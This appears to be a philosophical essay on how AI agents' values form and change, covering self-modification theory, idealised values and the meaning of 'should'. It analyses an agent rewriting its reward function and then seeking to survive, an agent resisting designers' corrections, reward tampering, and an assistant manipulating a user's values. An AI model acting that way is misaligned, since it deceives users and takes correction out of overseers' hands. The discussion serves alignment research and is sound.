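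Campolo proposes an experiment to find out how much an agent's starting evaluation matters. He would train agents with different starting evaluations in different environments, and the more they converged, the less he would worry about the starting point. This is a sensible test, but it would be hard to carry out with today's language models because they all learn from human writing, and their agreement could come from what they have read. Campolo accepts this problem and suggests training a model from scratch on different data. Even then, convergence wouldn't show that the agents had found the right values, since they might share a mistake that comes from the way they learn.

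### Judging a change by present or future values

An agent that can choose its own values needs a standard for comparing them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens under different standards. In its model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that can replace the agent's utility function or policy.

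Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility function is the latest reward. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace this function with one that always returns 1. To see how different agents would respond, suppose careful play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, while an agent with the new function would play carelessly and earn 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant amount per step adds up to ten times that amount. The totals below count from the next step.

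| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later play to be | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Unaffected | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Unaffected | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present function | Whatever the change leads to | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent's best possible policy, whatever the circumstances, is to replace its evaluation function with one that is always 1. Like giving every checkers position the same score, this makes the agent's evaluation perfectly coherent. Letting the agent foresee how its play would change makes no difference, because it expects to score every result equally. In the worst case, it would aim only to survive so that it keeps getting its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

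The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options, so it might disable its own abilities by accident. Designers can easily produce such an agent by treating it as separate from the world it acts on, because its calculations then leave out how its actions affect it.

The realistic agent refuses because its successor would lose more games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues show that the result holds without this condition. Even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, it changes only to policies that are as good as the original, judged by its first utility function. It can still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, as long as it plays equally well.

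Their proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report false wins, because that changes the rewards, not the function. Stability becomes a drawback when the original function is wrong. If the designers try to correct a mistake in it, the realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it refused to type the command.

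By the realistic standard, many of the changes Ngo describes would look like damage. If the colleague valued honesty for its own sake and foresaw that utilitarianism would make her lie, she would have a reason not to become a utilitarian. Ngo makes a similar point about the extreme case of an AI system that comes to want only huge numbers of some tiny molecular shape. Earlier versions of the system would find that goal alien and hesitate to let their values change so far. But this protection requires foresight, and the theorem applies to agents that already have a single utility function. Campolo's wanton has only competing forces and no settled standard for rejecting a change.

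The realistic standard also creates a problem for Campolo, since a realistic agent that expected its reasoning to replace its utility function would try to prevent this. Everitt and colleagues note the same difficulty for systems that learn human values by changing their utility functions, because these systems would have an incentive to turn themselves into ones that no longer learn. They don't count ordinary learning, including standard temporal-difference methods, as self-modification, because the agent follows one overall policy that already covers how to respond to experience. Designers could try something similar with values by giving the agent a fixed goal of finding out what is good and acting on it, but they would then have to specify what counts as finding out what is good.

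### Judging a change by later endorsement

People often judge changes in themselves in hindsight. Someone who hated piano lessons as a child may be grateful for them at thirty. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use this kind of judgment in a proposal for AI systems that interact with people over long periods. They argue that because people form preferences partly through interaction, such a system will inevitably influence what its users want. Designers should therefore, in their view, set limits on how it does so.

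One of their limits on the system is reflective endorsement. The person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, including the system's actions and the changes in her, must stay below a set tolerance. Her dissatisfaction is judged by the preferences she has at the end, and it is high if she would prefer a readily available alternative. This limit is meant to keep a system from satisfying momentary wants that people later regret, while allowing things that are unpleasant now and welcome later.

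A manipulative system could pass this test, so the test isn't enough on its own. Suppose a company that sells evacuation services gives the flood planner an assistant. In January she scores the levee plan 10 and evacuation 4. All year the assistant shows her touching stories of families who started again elsewhere, and hardly mentions those who wanted to stay. By December she scores the levee 3 and evacuation 9, and has signed the evacuation contract. She has no regrets, so her measured dissatisfaction is 0. It would also have been 0 if the assistant had left her values alone and she had built the levee. A system can lower later regret either by helping someone choose well or by changing her values until she approves of whatever she chose.

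Kanwal and Tran include other limits that would make this harder. One caps how far and how fast a person's preferences may move, compared with how they would have developed with, for example, minimal interference or a human tutor. Another requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow. The assistant would violate a strict cap, because her scores moved a long way. But if she had started with 6 for the levee and 5.5 for evacuation, lowering the first by a single point would have won the contract. The rule about factual errors might not help either, because every story could be true, and she could know how many families wanted to stay while caring less about them.

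A cap also limits good influences. An assistant might introduce some tenants to the official who counts only homeowners' losses, and his values might change even more than the planner's did. Kanwal and Tran recognise that comparing with what would have happened without intervention is a poor guide when existing preferences reflect things like discrimination or addiction. They conclude that designers have to decide which changes count as improvements.

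Carroll and colleagues propose a much stricter test, which accepts a way of acting only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every evaluation the person might have. The evacuation company's assistant fails, because without it the planner would have built the levee, and by her January values evacuation is worth 6 less than the levee. Doing nothing always passes, and may be the only option that does. The assistant that introduces the official to tenants would also fail, since he might then spend money on them that he now thinks should go to homeowners.

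## Defining an agent's values by what it would accept on reflection

The flood planner's evacuation contract passes a test of later endorsement, because she was content with it after a year of one-sided stories. An alternative is to specify in advance which changes count as improvements, such as learning more facts or reasoning more carefully, and to define a person's values as what she would value after those changes. Philosophers have used such idealised values to explain what is good for people, and AI researchers have used them to describe a goal that nobody knows how to write down directly.

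### Ideal advisors

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to pursue in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids instead. The informed Lonnie is advising his actual self, so he needn't want a drink himself.

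Michael Smith presents a similar theory of reasons for action in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025). In his theory, an ideal agent has a plan for every situation, including those in which its abilities are limited, and an ordinary person has reason to carry out her ideal counterpart's plan for her situation. An ideal planner would know which residents would refuse to leave, but she would want the actual planner, who doesn't know, to knock on every door.

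These theories depend on what makes the advisor ideal. Followers of David Hume say that wanting something for its own sake is neither rational nor irrational. In the version Smith takes from Bernard Williams, idealising a person therefore corrects only her ignorance, her unjustified beliefs and her mistakes about how to get what she wants. If the official who counts only homeowners' losses is indifferent to tenants, and not because of any such error, his ideal counterpart would be indifferent to them too.

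Smith argues that this view contradicts itself. An ideal agent has the greatest possible ability to learn about the world and satisfy its desires, and it must have this ability robustly, meaning that it would keep most of it in slightly worse circumstances. Its ability today therefore can't depend on the luck that its earlier self didn't want to deceive or sabotage it. The simplest way to remove this dependence on luck is for every ideal agent to want to have these abilities and to want not to interfere with its own later use of them. Other people could also deceive or sabotage it, so Smith concludes that ideal agents must live among others like them, who all want every agent to have such abilities and be free to use them. If Smith is right, the official's ideal counterpart would want to help tenants.

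A Humean could reject the requirement of robustness, or say that an agent could protect itself in other ways, such as with locks and police. An agent is also protected by its neighbours' goodwill towards it, rather than by its own goodwill towards them. Smith can answer that the neighbours are ideal agents too, so whatever being ideal requires of them, it requires of everyone. But then an agent can be ideal only if its neighbours are too, and the official may wonder why he should take advice from someone in such different circumstances.

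### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a version of the idea with AI in mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring him the lemonade because you expect he would have asked for it if he had known. You have extrapolated what he wants by imagining him with better information.

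Yudkowsky extrapolates in two other directions. A person could consider more arguments, as when someone bent on revenge gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The person could also gain self-knowledge and some self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, apparently out of goodwill, might change their mind if they saw how bitter they felt towards the people who wear them.

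This approach appeals to AI designers because the result can be wiser than the people who specify it. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a powerful AI with their own values, it might have promoted glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to do "what is right" wouldn't have helped, because a computer needs a question whose answer it can compute. "What would the Greeks value if they learned and thought more?" is at least a candidate.

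The extrapolation starts from a person's actual mind at one moment, so if she later took a pill that made her want to commit murder, that would not make murder right by this definition. Yudkowsky counts only changes of mind that come from arguments valid by standards she would endorse, which rules out a rotating pattern of pixels that scrambled her brain and left her with new opinions. Whoever carries out the extrapolation has to know those standards first.

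### Christiano's formal definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying an AI system's values through a procedure instead of listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a basic form, where w is a possible world:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to make such a definition exact. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal first gives a mathematical model of one human brain, then describes an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever utility function the brain produces at the end.

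The essay compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition fixes n exactly, although nobody could count that many primes. Mathematicians can still estimate n, and the hope is that an AI system could similarly estimate U without running the centuries of thought.

Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later acknowledged that an AI system might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. The definition also relies on the judgment of a person who, in the model, has spent three centuries alone considering the question. That experience might make the person wise, but it might also leave them bored or insane.

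### Ku's rational utility function

June Ku objects that simulating a whole person reproduces that person's biases along with their reasoning. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, tries to isolate the standards a person uses to decide what to value. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it as a computer program written in a language close to set theory. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, so no real machine could run it as intended. Ku knows of one quantity in the program that is uncomputable even in principle, a measure of how far data can be compressed, and says a finite approximation could replace it.

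The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain carries out, which consists of beliefs, preferences and rules for turning them into decisions. This requires a translation between the brain's physical states and the algorithm's states. Translating the brain's present state and then running the algorithm must give the same decision as letting the brain run and then translating the result.

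More than one algorithm may meet this condition. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku's outline of the project, lists further criteria for choosing among them. The chosen algorithm should greatly compress the description of how the brain works and explain as much of the brain as possible. It should also have coherent probabilities and choose effective means to its ends. This last criterion is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and it counts against anti-rational explanations of behaviour.

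The program then works out what the brain's beliefs and preferences refer to. The simplest mental states refer to the brain's own sensations, and others combine these by logic and causation, as in "whatever is causing these sensations". The program can trace these combinations to things in the world, and so turn the planner's preference about "the levee" into a preference about an actual bank of earth.

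Some of the preferences the program finds are higher-order, meaning that they evaluate decisions about what to value or how to decide. Ku first tried to read these preferences out of the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The program instead simulates every way the person's life might continue and weights each continuation based on how well its decisions about values satisfy her higher-order preferences, how much it remains the same agent, and how likely it is.

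Suppose the flood planner has three possible continuations. For illustration, we can score each factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores:

| What she does | Satisfies higher-order preferences | Same agent | Likelihood | Product | Her final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies flood records | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | Levee, evacuation, supplies |
| Interviews residents | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 | Evacuation, supplies, levee |
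| Watches hypnotic adverts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Supplies, levee, evacuation |

The adverts drop out, and the other two continuations have 70% and 30% of the weight. A social welfare rule, which is a rule for combining several people's preferences into one ranking, then combines them. Ku describes such a rule as finding a centre of gravity. A simple version ranks the plans by their average position:

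levee: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6
evacuation: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7
supplies: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7

The levee has the best average position, so it comes first in her rational utility function. Ku then applies a social welfare rule again, this time to different people's rational utility functions, to get a goal for an AI system.

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. Compromise makes most sense between people, because each has a claim to be heard. But if the planner changes her mind after interviewing residents because she noticed something the flood records left out, we might want to follow that continuation and ignore the other.

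### Gambles and merged outcomes

A reader of Ku's outline pointed out that a ranking of outcomes alone doesn't settle choices between gambles. The planner's colleague prefers evacuation to an even chance of the levee or supplies, but someone else could rank the three plans in the same order and prefer the gamble. Ku agreed and said the rankings would probably have to cover gambles too. That would distinguish the two people, but their combined ranking could still be incoherent. Ranking gambles by their average position in the individual rankings can violate the independence axiom even when each person's own preferences satisfy it.

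The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose the supplies could go in a north depot or a south depot, and every version of the planner thinks the two are equally good. If we list them separately, the levee falls from third to fourth in the order she reaches by interviewing residents. Its average position becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, so evacuation, still at 1.7, now comes first even though her values haven't changed.

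Ku replied that the first version of the program takes the description of the world as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own model. But the result still depends on whether that description separates the depots. This is a particular problem for agents that refine their values, since any new distinction, even one that nobody cares about, could change the compromise.

One repair would be to score each continuation's best plan 1 and its worst 0, then take a weighted average of the scores. Listing an extra depot would then make no difference, but we would need a reason to treat the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, including people who hardly care which plan the council picks.

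### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong proposed a method that stays much closer to the preferences a person has now. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring about what a person wants, but people supply the right assumptions. Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are found in people's mental models of situations.

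The basic unit is a partial preference, which compares situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wanting to be rich rather than poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels it. To interpret a partial preference, the AI system must know what the person's mental symbols refer to. Armstrong proposes checking which features of the world each symbol helps to predict.

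Nobody has all their preferences in mind at once, so Armstrong includes among a person's preferences the answers she would give to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions she can answer without a long chain of reasoning. The questions are kept short because a longer conversation could create new preferences instead of revealing existing ones.

The AI system groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all possible worlds, so that a fear of mugging might become a general aversion to violence and theft. It puts the groups on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight, because ordinary concepts may not apply there. For instance, conscious plants might not be plants in the usual sense.

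Most conflicts between preferences become trade-offs in the weighted sum, but a person may also have views about which of her preferences deserve weight. Suppose the planner's colleague grew up on the east bank of the river and can protect only one bank. Her loyalty to the east bank has a weight of 5, and her wish to protect as many people as possible, which favours the west bank, has a weight of 4. These weights alone would lead her to protect the east bank.

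She also wishes she were less partial to her old neighbourhood. Armstrong doesn't give an exact formula, so suppose this higher-order preference cuts the weight of her loyalty by 40%, from 5 to 3. The west now wins by 4 to 3. If the wish were weaker and cut the weight by only 10%, her loyalty would have a weight of 4.5 and the east would win.

Suppose she also thinks people should stand by the place they come from, which by itself would raise the weight of her loyalty by 25%. The method first combines the two higher-order preferences, giving a net cut of 15%. Loyalty then has a weight of 4.25, and the east wins again.

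Higher-order preferences can also concern the method itself, such as a wish to give more weight to simple preferences. To avoid circularity, Armstrong requires an order in which each higher-order preference affects only those below it. Some preferences don't fit into any such order. For example, "simple preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it would lower its own weight.

Many people would also reject any values that a machine told them were theirs. Armstrong suggests involving them in building the utility function, and raises the possibility of the AI system subtly manipulating them into accepting a result known to be safe. One reader answered that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and might rebel more, which seems a good reason not to manipulate them.

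Another reader asked how the method would extend a preference for positive conscious experiences to all possible worlds, when philosophers can't agree on which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong accepted that standard machine learning can't yet do this, but he hopes that even a rough version of the method would avoid the worst mistakes. For example, an AI system might calculate that abolishing human contact would spare people pain, but most people have strong preferences against total loneliness, and a capable system should be able to detect them. That hope is plausible for disasters that anyone would recognise, but a rough version would offer less protection against subtle ones.

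Armstrong's method removes preferences that rest on factual errors, such as a belief that trees can think, but he does not intend the result to be a moral ideal. A cruel person will still get a cruel utility function. The official who counts only homeowners' losses would get a utility function that counts only those losses, unless his other preferences conflicted with this.

### What separates improvement from distortion

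All these proposals need to distinguish improving a person's values from replacing them. We can identify the best judge of a factual question, such as what time it is, by checking who gets the answer right. But if a person's values are defined as whatever the procedure produces, there is no independent answer against which to check the procedure.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. After reading it, she would think it had opened her eyes, but now she would call it brainwashing. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the same method could have persuaded her of anything, as a drug or a pattern of pixels might. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. And the novel might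 work only because of what it says, in which case the test would not count it as brainwashing.

Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. A reader of the outline objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that people's quirks are much of what makes them individuals. Ku replied that removing distortion doesn't mean removing everything irrational. A simulation has to put the person in particular circumstances, and removing distortion is meant to stop those circumstances from changing her values in ways her standards don't support. Ku also doubts that any standards apply to all agents, so different people could keep different values.

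This gives a clear answer for people with clear higher-order standards. The altruist may have a firm policy on novels. But if she has never thought about it, her standards may not settle whether the change is an improvement or a distortion. Bad influences can also shape the standards. If the official's colleagues taught him to distrust any sympathy he feels for tenants, then under Ku's program, meeting tenants and coming to care about them would count as a distortion. Ku accepts that we can criticise a higher-order standard only by appealing to another one, or to the standard itself.

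Armstrong avoids much of the problem by excluding long arguments. The altruist's synthesised values would leave out the effect of a novel she hasn't read, but also what she would learn from a long and excellent book on ethics. The method therefore gives up some of the moral progress that made extrapolation attractive.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

Ideal advisors are supposed to know what each available life would be like. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that this may be impossible. Sobel argued that some knowledge of a life comes only from living it, and that if an advisor lived several lives in sequence, the earlier ones would affect the later. Someone who remembers ten years in banking, for example, can't experience Amish life as a woman who has never known any other way of life does. We could imagine that the advisor forgets each life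 before starting the next and then remembers them all at the end. But it is hard to say how anyone would react to remembering so much at once, or why we should trust the reaction.

Rosati added that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A shy person who wants to know how a bold person enjoys public life would have to become bold. An advisor who had taken on every such character in turn might no longer be someone whose opinion the shy person had reason to accept.

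A defender can reply that the advisor needs to know only what is relevant to the choice. Lonnie's advisor only needs to know about dehydration, and the flood planner could learn a good deal about farming by talking to farmers before deciding whether to become one. This reply works for many everyday choices, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that a fully informed advisor determines all of a person's values. Ku's program doesn't require one mind to hold every life, because each continuation reaches its own utility function. The program still has to compare those functions, and comparing them by average position can give a different result from comparing them by 0-to-1 scores.

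Carlsmith makes a related point by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which is roughly what he thinks it might take to have full information. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. It can only explain their appeal by loose comparison to happiness and abstract jazz, and it says the patterns are probably not conscious. It insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became that being, but he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or turned into an alien.

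### Whether different routes lead to different values

The galaxy-sized brain is also only one of the minds Carlsmith could become. If he met the same arguments in a different order, or thought about them among different people, he might end up wanting something else. His idealised values then depend on which process of reflection we choose, so we need a reason to choose one.

Carlsmith considers three possible reasons for choosing one idealisation procedure over another. We could favour a procedure whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the most tempting candidate because it leaves her no facts to discover, but facts don't determine how she should resolve conflicts among her values. We could use her present views about how to reflect, but these may be vague or inconsistent, and she might reconsider them. Or we could use the views about reflection that she would have after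 idealisation, but we can't find out what those are without first choosing a procedure.

Some supporters of indirect normativity hope that reflection will converge if it goes on long enough. One person's views may well settle eventually, but the altruist could settle permanently on egoism if she reads the novel and on altruism if she doesn't. Armstrong adds that the views of someone who thinks for a very long time may drift at random until they stop changing, so stability alone is a poor sign that they are right.

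Ku's program allows continuations to differ and averages over them. This always gives an answer, but it is hard to see why the altruist should act on a mixture of 70% altruism and 30% egoism when neither version of her would endorse that mixture. If Smith's argument works, all ideal agents would want to help others and not interfere with them, which would reduce the disagreement. They could still disagree about much else, including the galaxy-sized brain's patterns of light.

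Carlsmith concludes that we can't treat idealised values as an answer that already exists for us to find. The planner can still correct factual mistakes about how to get what she wants, and she can ask what she would think after studying the flood records or spending a month at the nursing home. But if those two versions of her disagree, she has to use the values she has now to decide how much authority to give each of them.

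## What it means to say that an agent should do something

The flood planner wants to know how much she should trust each of her possible future selves. Decision theory offers a simple reading of such "should" claims (philosophers often write "ought", which means the same here). "The agent should do X" is true relative to an evaluation function u and a body of information i if and only if X has the highest expected value of all the actions open to the agent, with outcomes scored by u and probabilities taken from i. The function must rank the options, so while the planner's preferences form a cycle, no claim of this kind is true relative to them.

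We still have to decide whose evaluation function and whose information to use. They could belong to the agent, to the person who says the agent should do something, or to an assessor (someone else who judges whether that claim is correct).

### Ten miners in two shafts

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) examines a case in which the choice of information matters. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and floodwater is coming. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If she blocks neither, both shafts will fill halfway and only the lowest miner will drown. She thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

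| Action | Saved if they are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

She should block neither, given her information. An assessor who knows the miners are in A expects blocking A to save ten, so given his information, she should block A. If the probability that they are in A is p, blocking A saves 10p miners on average and blocking B saves 10(1 - p). Blocking neither is best whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9, even though it is never best once we know where the miners are.

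This leads to a paradox. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuer should block A, and that if they are in B, she should block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that she should block one of the shafts, but we have just concluded that she should block neither. A shorter argument has an even stranger result. If she should block A if the miners are there, and it isn't true that she should block A, then the miners aren't in A, but we can't find out where they are just by reasoning about what she should do.

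Kolodny and MacFarlane say the error is in the step from "if P, then she should do X" and "P" to "she should do X". On their account, "if P" temporarily adds P to the information used to judge what she should do. To evaluate "if the miners are in A, she should block A", we consider only the possibilities in which they are in A and ask what is best. Blocking A saves all ten in those possibilities, so the sentence is true. But the miners can be in A without the rescuer knowing it, and given her own information, blocking neither is still best.

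This means giving up modus ponens, one of the most basic rules of logic, for some sentences. We can still use the rule when we already know P, or when the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information. For example, suppose the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. Then they have one of those tools, whatever anyone knows.

### Whose information counts

Objectivists hold that an agent should do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. The rescuer can't work out what that is, so the advice is useless to her. The philosopher G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying we should do something if it is probably best. But this can't justify blocking neither, because the rescuer knows that blocking neither is not best in light of all the facts.

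Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road. There is probably no car coming, so speeding through is probably best. Suppose speeding through is worth 1 if the road is clear and -1,000 if a car is coming, and the chance of a car is 1%. The expected value of speeding through is 0.99 - 10 = -9.01, so the driver should slow down. If the hazard were a puddle, and hitting it were worth -2, the expected value would be 0.97 and the driver could speed through. The probabilities and the order of the outcomes are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because a crash is much worse than a puddle.

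Subjectivists hold that an agent should do what is best in light of what she knows. This fits how the rescuer deliberates but makes advice hard to understand. Suppose an adviser who knows where the miners are tells her, "No, you should block A." If what she should do depends on her information, his claim is false, and he knows it. A subjectivist can say that hearing the advice gives her the information that makes it true. But if she has good reason to distrust the adviser, she doesn't learn where the miners are, and he still seems right to believe that she should block A.

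Perhaps "should" has both an objective and a subjective sense. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* describes a doctor whose drug will cure her patient, although all her evidence suggests it will kill him. In the objective sense, she should give him the drug, but in the subjective sense she should not. The paper maintains that a real dispute remains even if the word has both senses. This seems right, because the doctor still has to decide which sense to act on.

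Two senses of "should" are also too few. In another version of the miners case, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuer does. He knows that blocking A will save nine miners wherever they are, while each of the other options will save all or none, so he tells her to block A. That is best given what he knows, but not given all the facts or what she knows. We would therefore need a third sense for his information, and more for other advisers.

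Contextualists therefore say that "should" has one meaning, but that the conversational context determines which information it refers to. In *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (2010), Björnsson and Finlay suggest that when an agent deliberates about what she should do, "should" usually refers to the best information she will have by the time she must act. On this view, if a physicist unexpectedly arrives before the rescuer must act and reveals that the miners are in A, the rescuer's earlier claim that she should block neither shaft was false, though it was reasonable when she made it.

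But suppose the physicist is watching on closed-circuit television and can't contact her. The physicist might still say, "No, she should block A", even though that is false relative to the rescuer's information. Björnsson and Finlay answer that "no" doesn't always reject the speaker's claim. If someone says "I can't believe how healthy John looks", a friend can reply "No, neither can I", where "no" answers whether the friend can believe it. Similarly, the physicist rejects the claim that the rescuer's words would have made if she had known more, because that claim is the one that matters for saving lives.

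Kolodny and MacFarlane prefer relativism, which holds that the rescuer and the physicist assess a single claim whose truth depends on who assesses it. A claim made in context c1 is true as assessed from context c2 if and only if it is true given the facts at c1 and the information relevant at c2. The claim that the rescuer should block neither is therefore true when she assesses it and false when the physicist does, so they contradict each other directly.

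Relativism has trouble with judgments in hindsight. Once everyone knows that the miners were in A, it still seems correct to say that the rescuer did what she should have done. Relativists can reply that an assessor may use someone else's information, including what the rescuer knew at the time. Björnsson and Finlay point out that relativism then needs an account of when assessors do this, which will be about as complicated as their own account of "no", and they think this may end in a stalemate. Both sides agree on which action has the highest expected value given each person's information. They disagree about how the word "should" works, and we can avoid that dispute by stating whose information we mean.

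### Changing the values

We can also keep the information fixed and change the evaluation function. If saving all ten counts as 1 and anything less counts as 0, then blocking either shaft has an expected value of 0.5 and blocking neither has 0, so under this function the rescuer should block one of the shafts.

Suppose the mine's owner hates the miners and values each death at 1. He expects five deaths from blocking either shaft and one from blocking neither, so by his own values he should block a shaft. His preferences can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Most people would say that he should block neither, but we can't tell from the decision-theoretic reading whether he is mistaken in disagreeing.

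The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. A man who wants gin, for example, has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. Two people who disagree about whether the owner has a reason to save the miners are therefore disagreeing about his psychology. He might have a reason because he loves one miner's daughter, even if he hasn't thought about how she would feel. If nothing he cares about could lead him to save them, he has no reason to, and he isn't mistaken in refusing. Williams thought we could still call such a person cruel or selfish.

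Christine Korsgaard objected that this conclusion depends on what sound deliberation involves. If reason requires concern for other people, then anyone who deliberates well will come to have that concern, whatever he wanted at first. A follower of Williams can ask for proof that reason requires this. Smith's argument that ideal agents would all want to help each other is a disputed attempt to provide that proof.

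### Relative to an end or to an assessor

Finlay (2021), in *Oughts and Ends*, analyses "should" in terms of probability. The word's basic use is predictive, as in "it should rain tomorrow". To give advice about means, we add an end with the phrase "in order that". On a simple version of this analysis, "in order that nobody drowns, the planner should evacuate" means that if nobody drowns, the planner most likely evacuated.

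The result of this version depends on how likely each choice is beforehand. Suppose evacuation always works, repairing the levee works half the time, and she is 90% likely to choose the levee. If nobody drowns, the chance that she chose the levee is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, even though evacuation is the better means. A defender can ignore her habits and treat both choices as equally likely beforehand. Then, if nobody drowns, the chance that she evacuated is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

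Moral claims are harder for the theory to explain, because people who disagree about morality may have different ends. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he should report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and we reject that belief. But if his "should" refers to a standard that accepts slavery and ours refers to one that doesn't, his belief doesn't contradict what we say.

Björnsson and Finlay accept this consequence but maintain that we still disagree with Huck about what to do, since he favours reporting fugitives and we oppose it. When we call his belief false, we are assessing it as if it were about our standard, because that is the standard we want people to follow. They note that anthropologists, who take no side, readily describe what people should do by the standards of another culture. The owner likewise makes no mistake if he means that he should block a shaft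 in order to cause deaths. We can call him mistaken by our standard, but this doesn't identify an error in what he actually believes.

Relativism about values avoids the problem of people talking past each other. John MacFarlane develops the general idea of relative truth in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), and *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman* lists claims about taste and about what people should do among the idea's applications. The miners argument concerns information, but a relativist could let the assessor's values matter in the same way. The claim that the owner should block neither shaft would then be true when assessed by our values and false when assessed by his. We and he would be disputing the same claim, and each side could correctly call the other mistaken.

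Critics reasonably ask why anyone would argue about a claim that is true for one side and false for the other. A relativist can answer that treating such claims as contradictory encourages people to reach a common view, which is useful when they have to act together. This explains why we might treat the claims that way, but it gives the owner no reason to adopt our values rather than wait for us to adopt his.

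### A plan for someone else's situation

Allan Gibbard holds that to think you should do something is to plan to do it. When we say that the owner should block neither shaft, we express a plan for what to do if we were in exactly his situation, including his hatred of the miners, which we can plan to resist. Gibbard discusses a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants only to make others suffer. On his view, we can disagree with Caligula about what to do without finding any error in his logic or his facts. When we call Caligula's judgment mistaken, we express our own plan rather than report a fact that would settle the matter for everyone.

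The best-known difficulty for such views is the Frege–Geach problem. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) illustrates it with the sentence "if stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong". Someone can say this without expressing disapproval of stealing. If "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval only when it stands alone, its meaning seems to change inside the longer sentence, and then we couldn't combine the two sentences in a valid argument.

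Gibbard solves this by treating a judgment as ruling out combinations of facts and plans. Suppose the planner thinks that either the river will stay low or she should evacuate. She rules out any combination in which the river rises and she plans to stay. If she then learns that the river will rise, the only combinations left are ones in which she plans to evacuate, so she can validly conclude that she should. This handles the logic well for one person, but critics doubt that it explains why two people's plans contradict each other, since one person can plan to go north and another to go south without disagreeing.

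### A fixed standard in the speaker's mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) begins with how people plan. If we should save a child from a train, then we should flip the switch that stops the train, pull the string that flips the switch, and press the button that pulls the string. A simple machine could do the same by labelling every action that leads to the child's survival. For the machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks that for a person it stands for an enormous computation, which takes into account whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change the person's mind.

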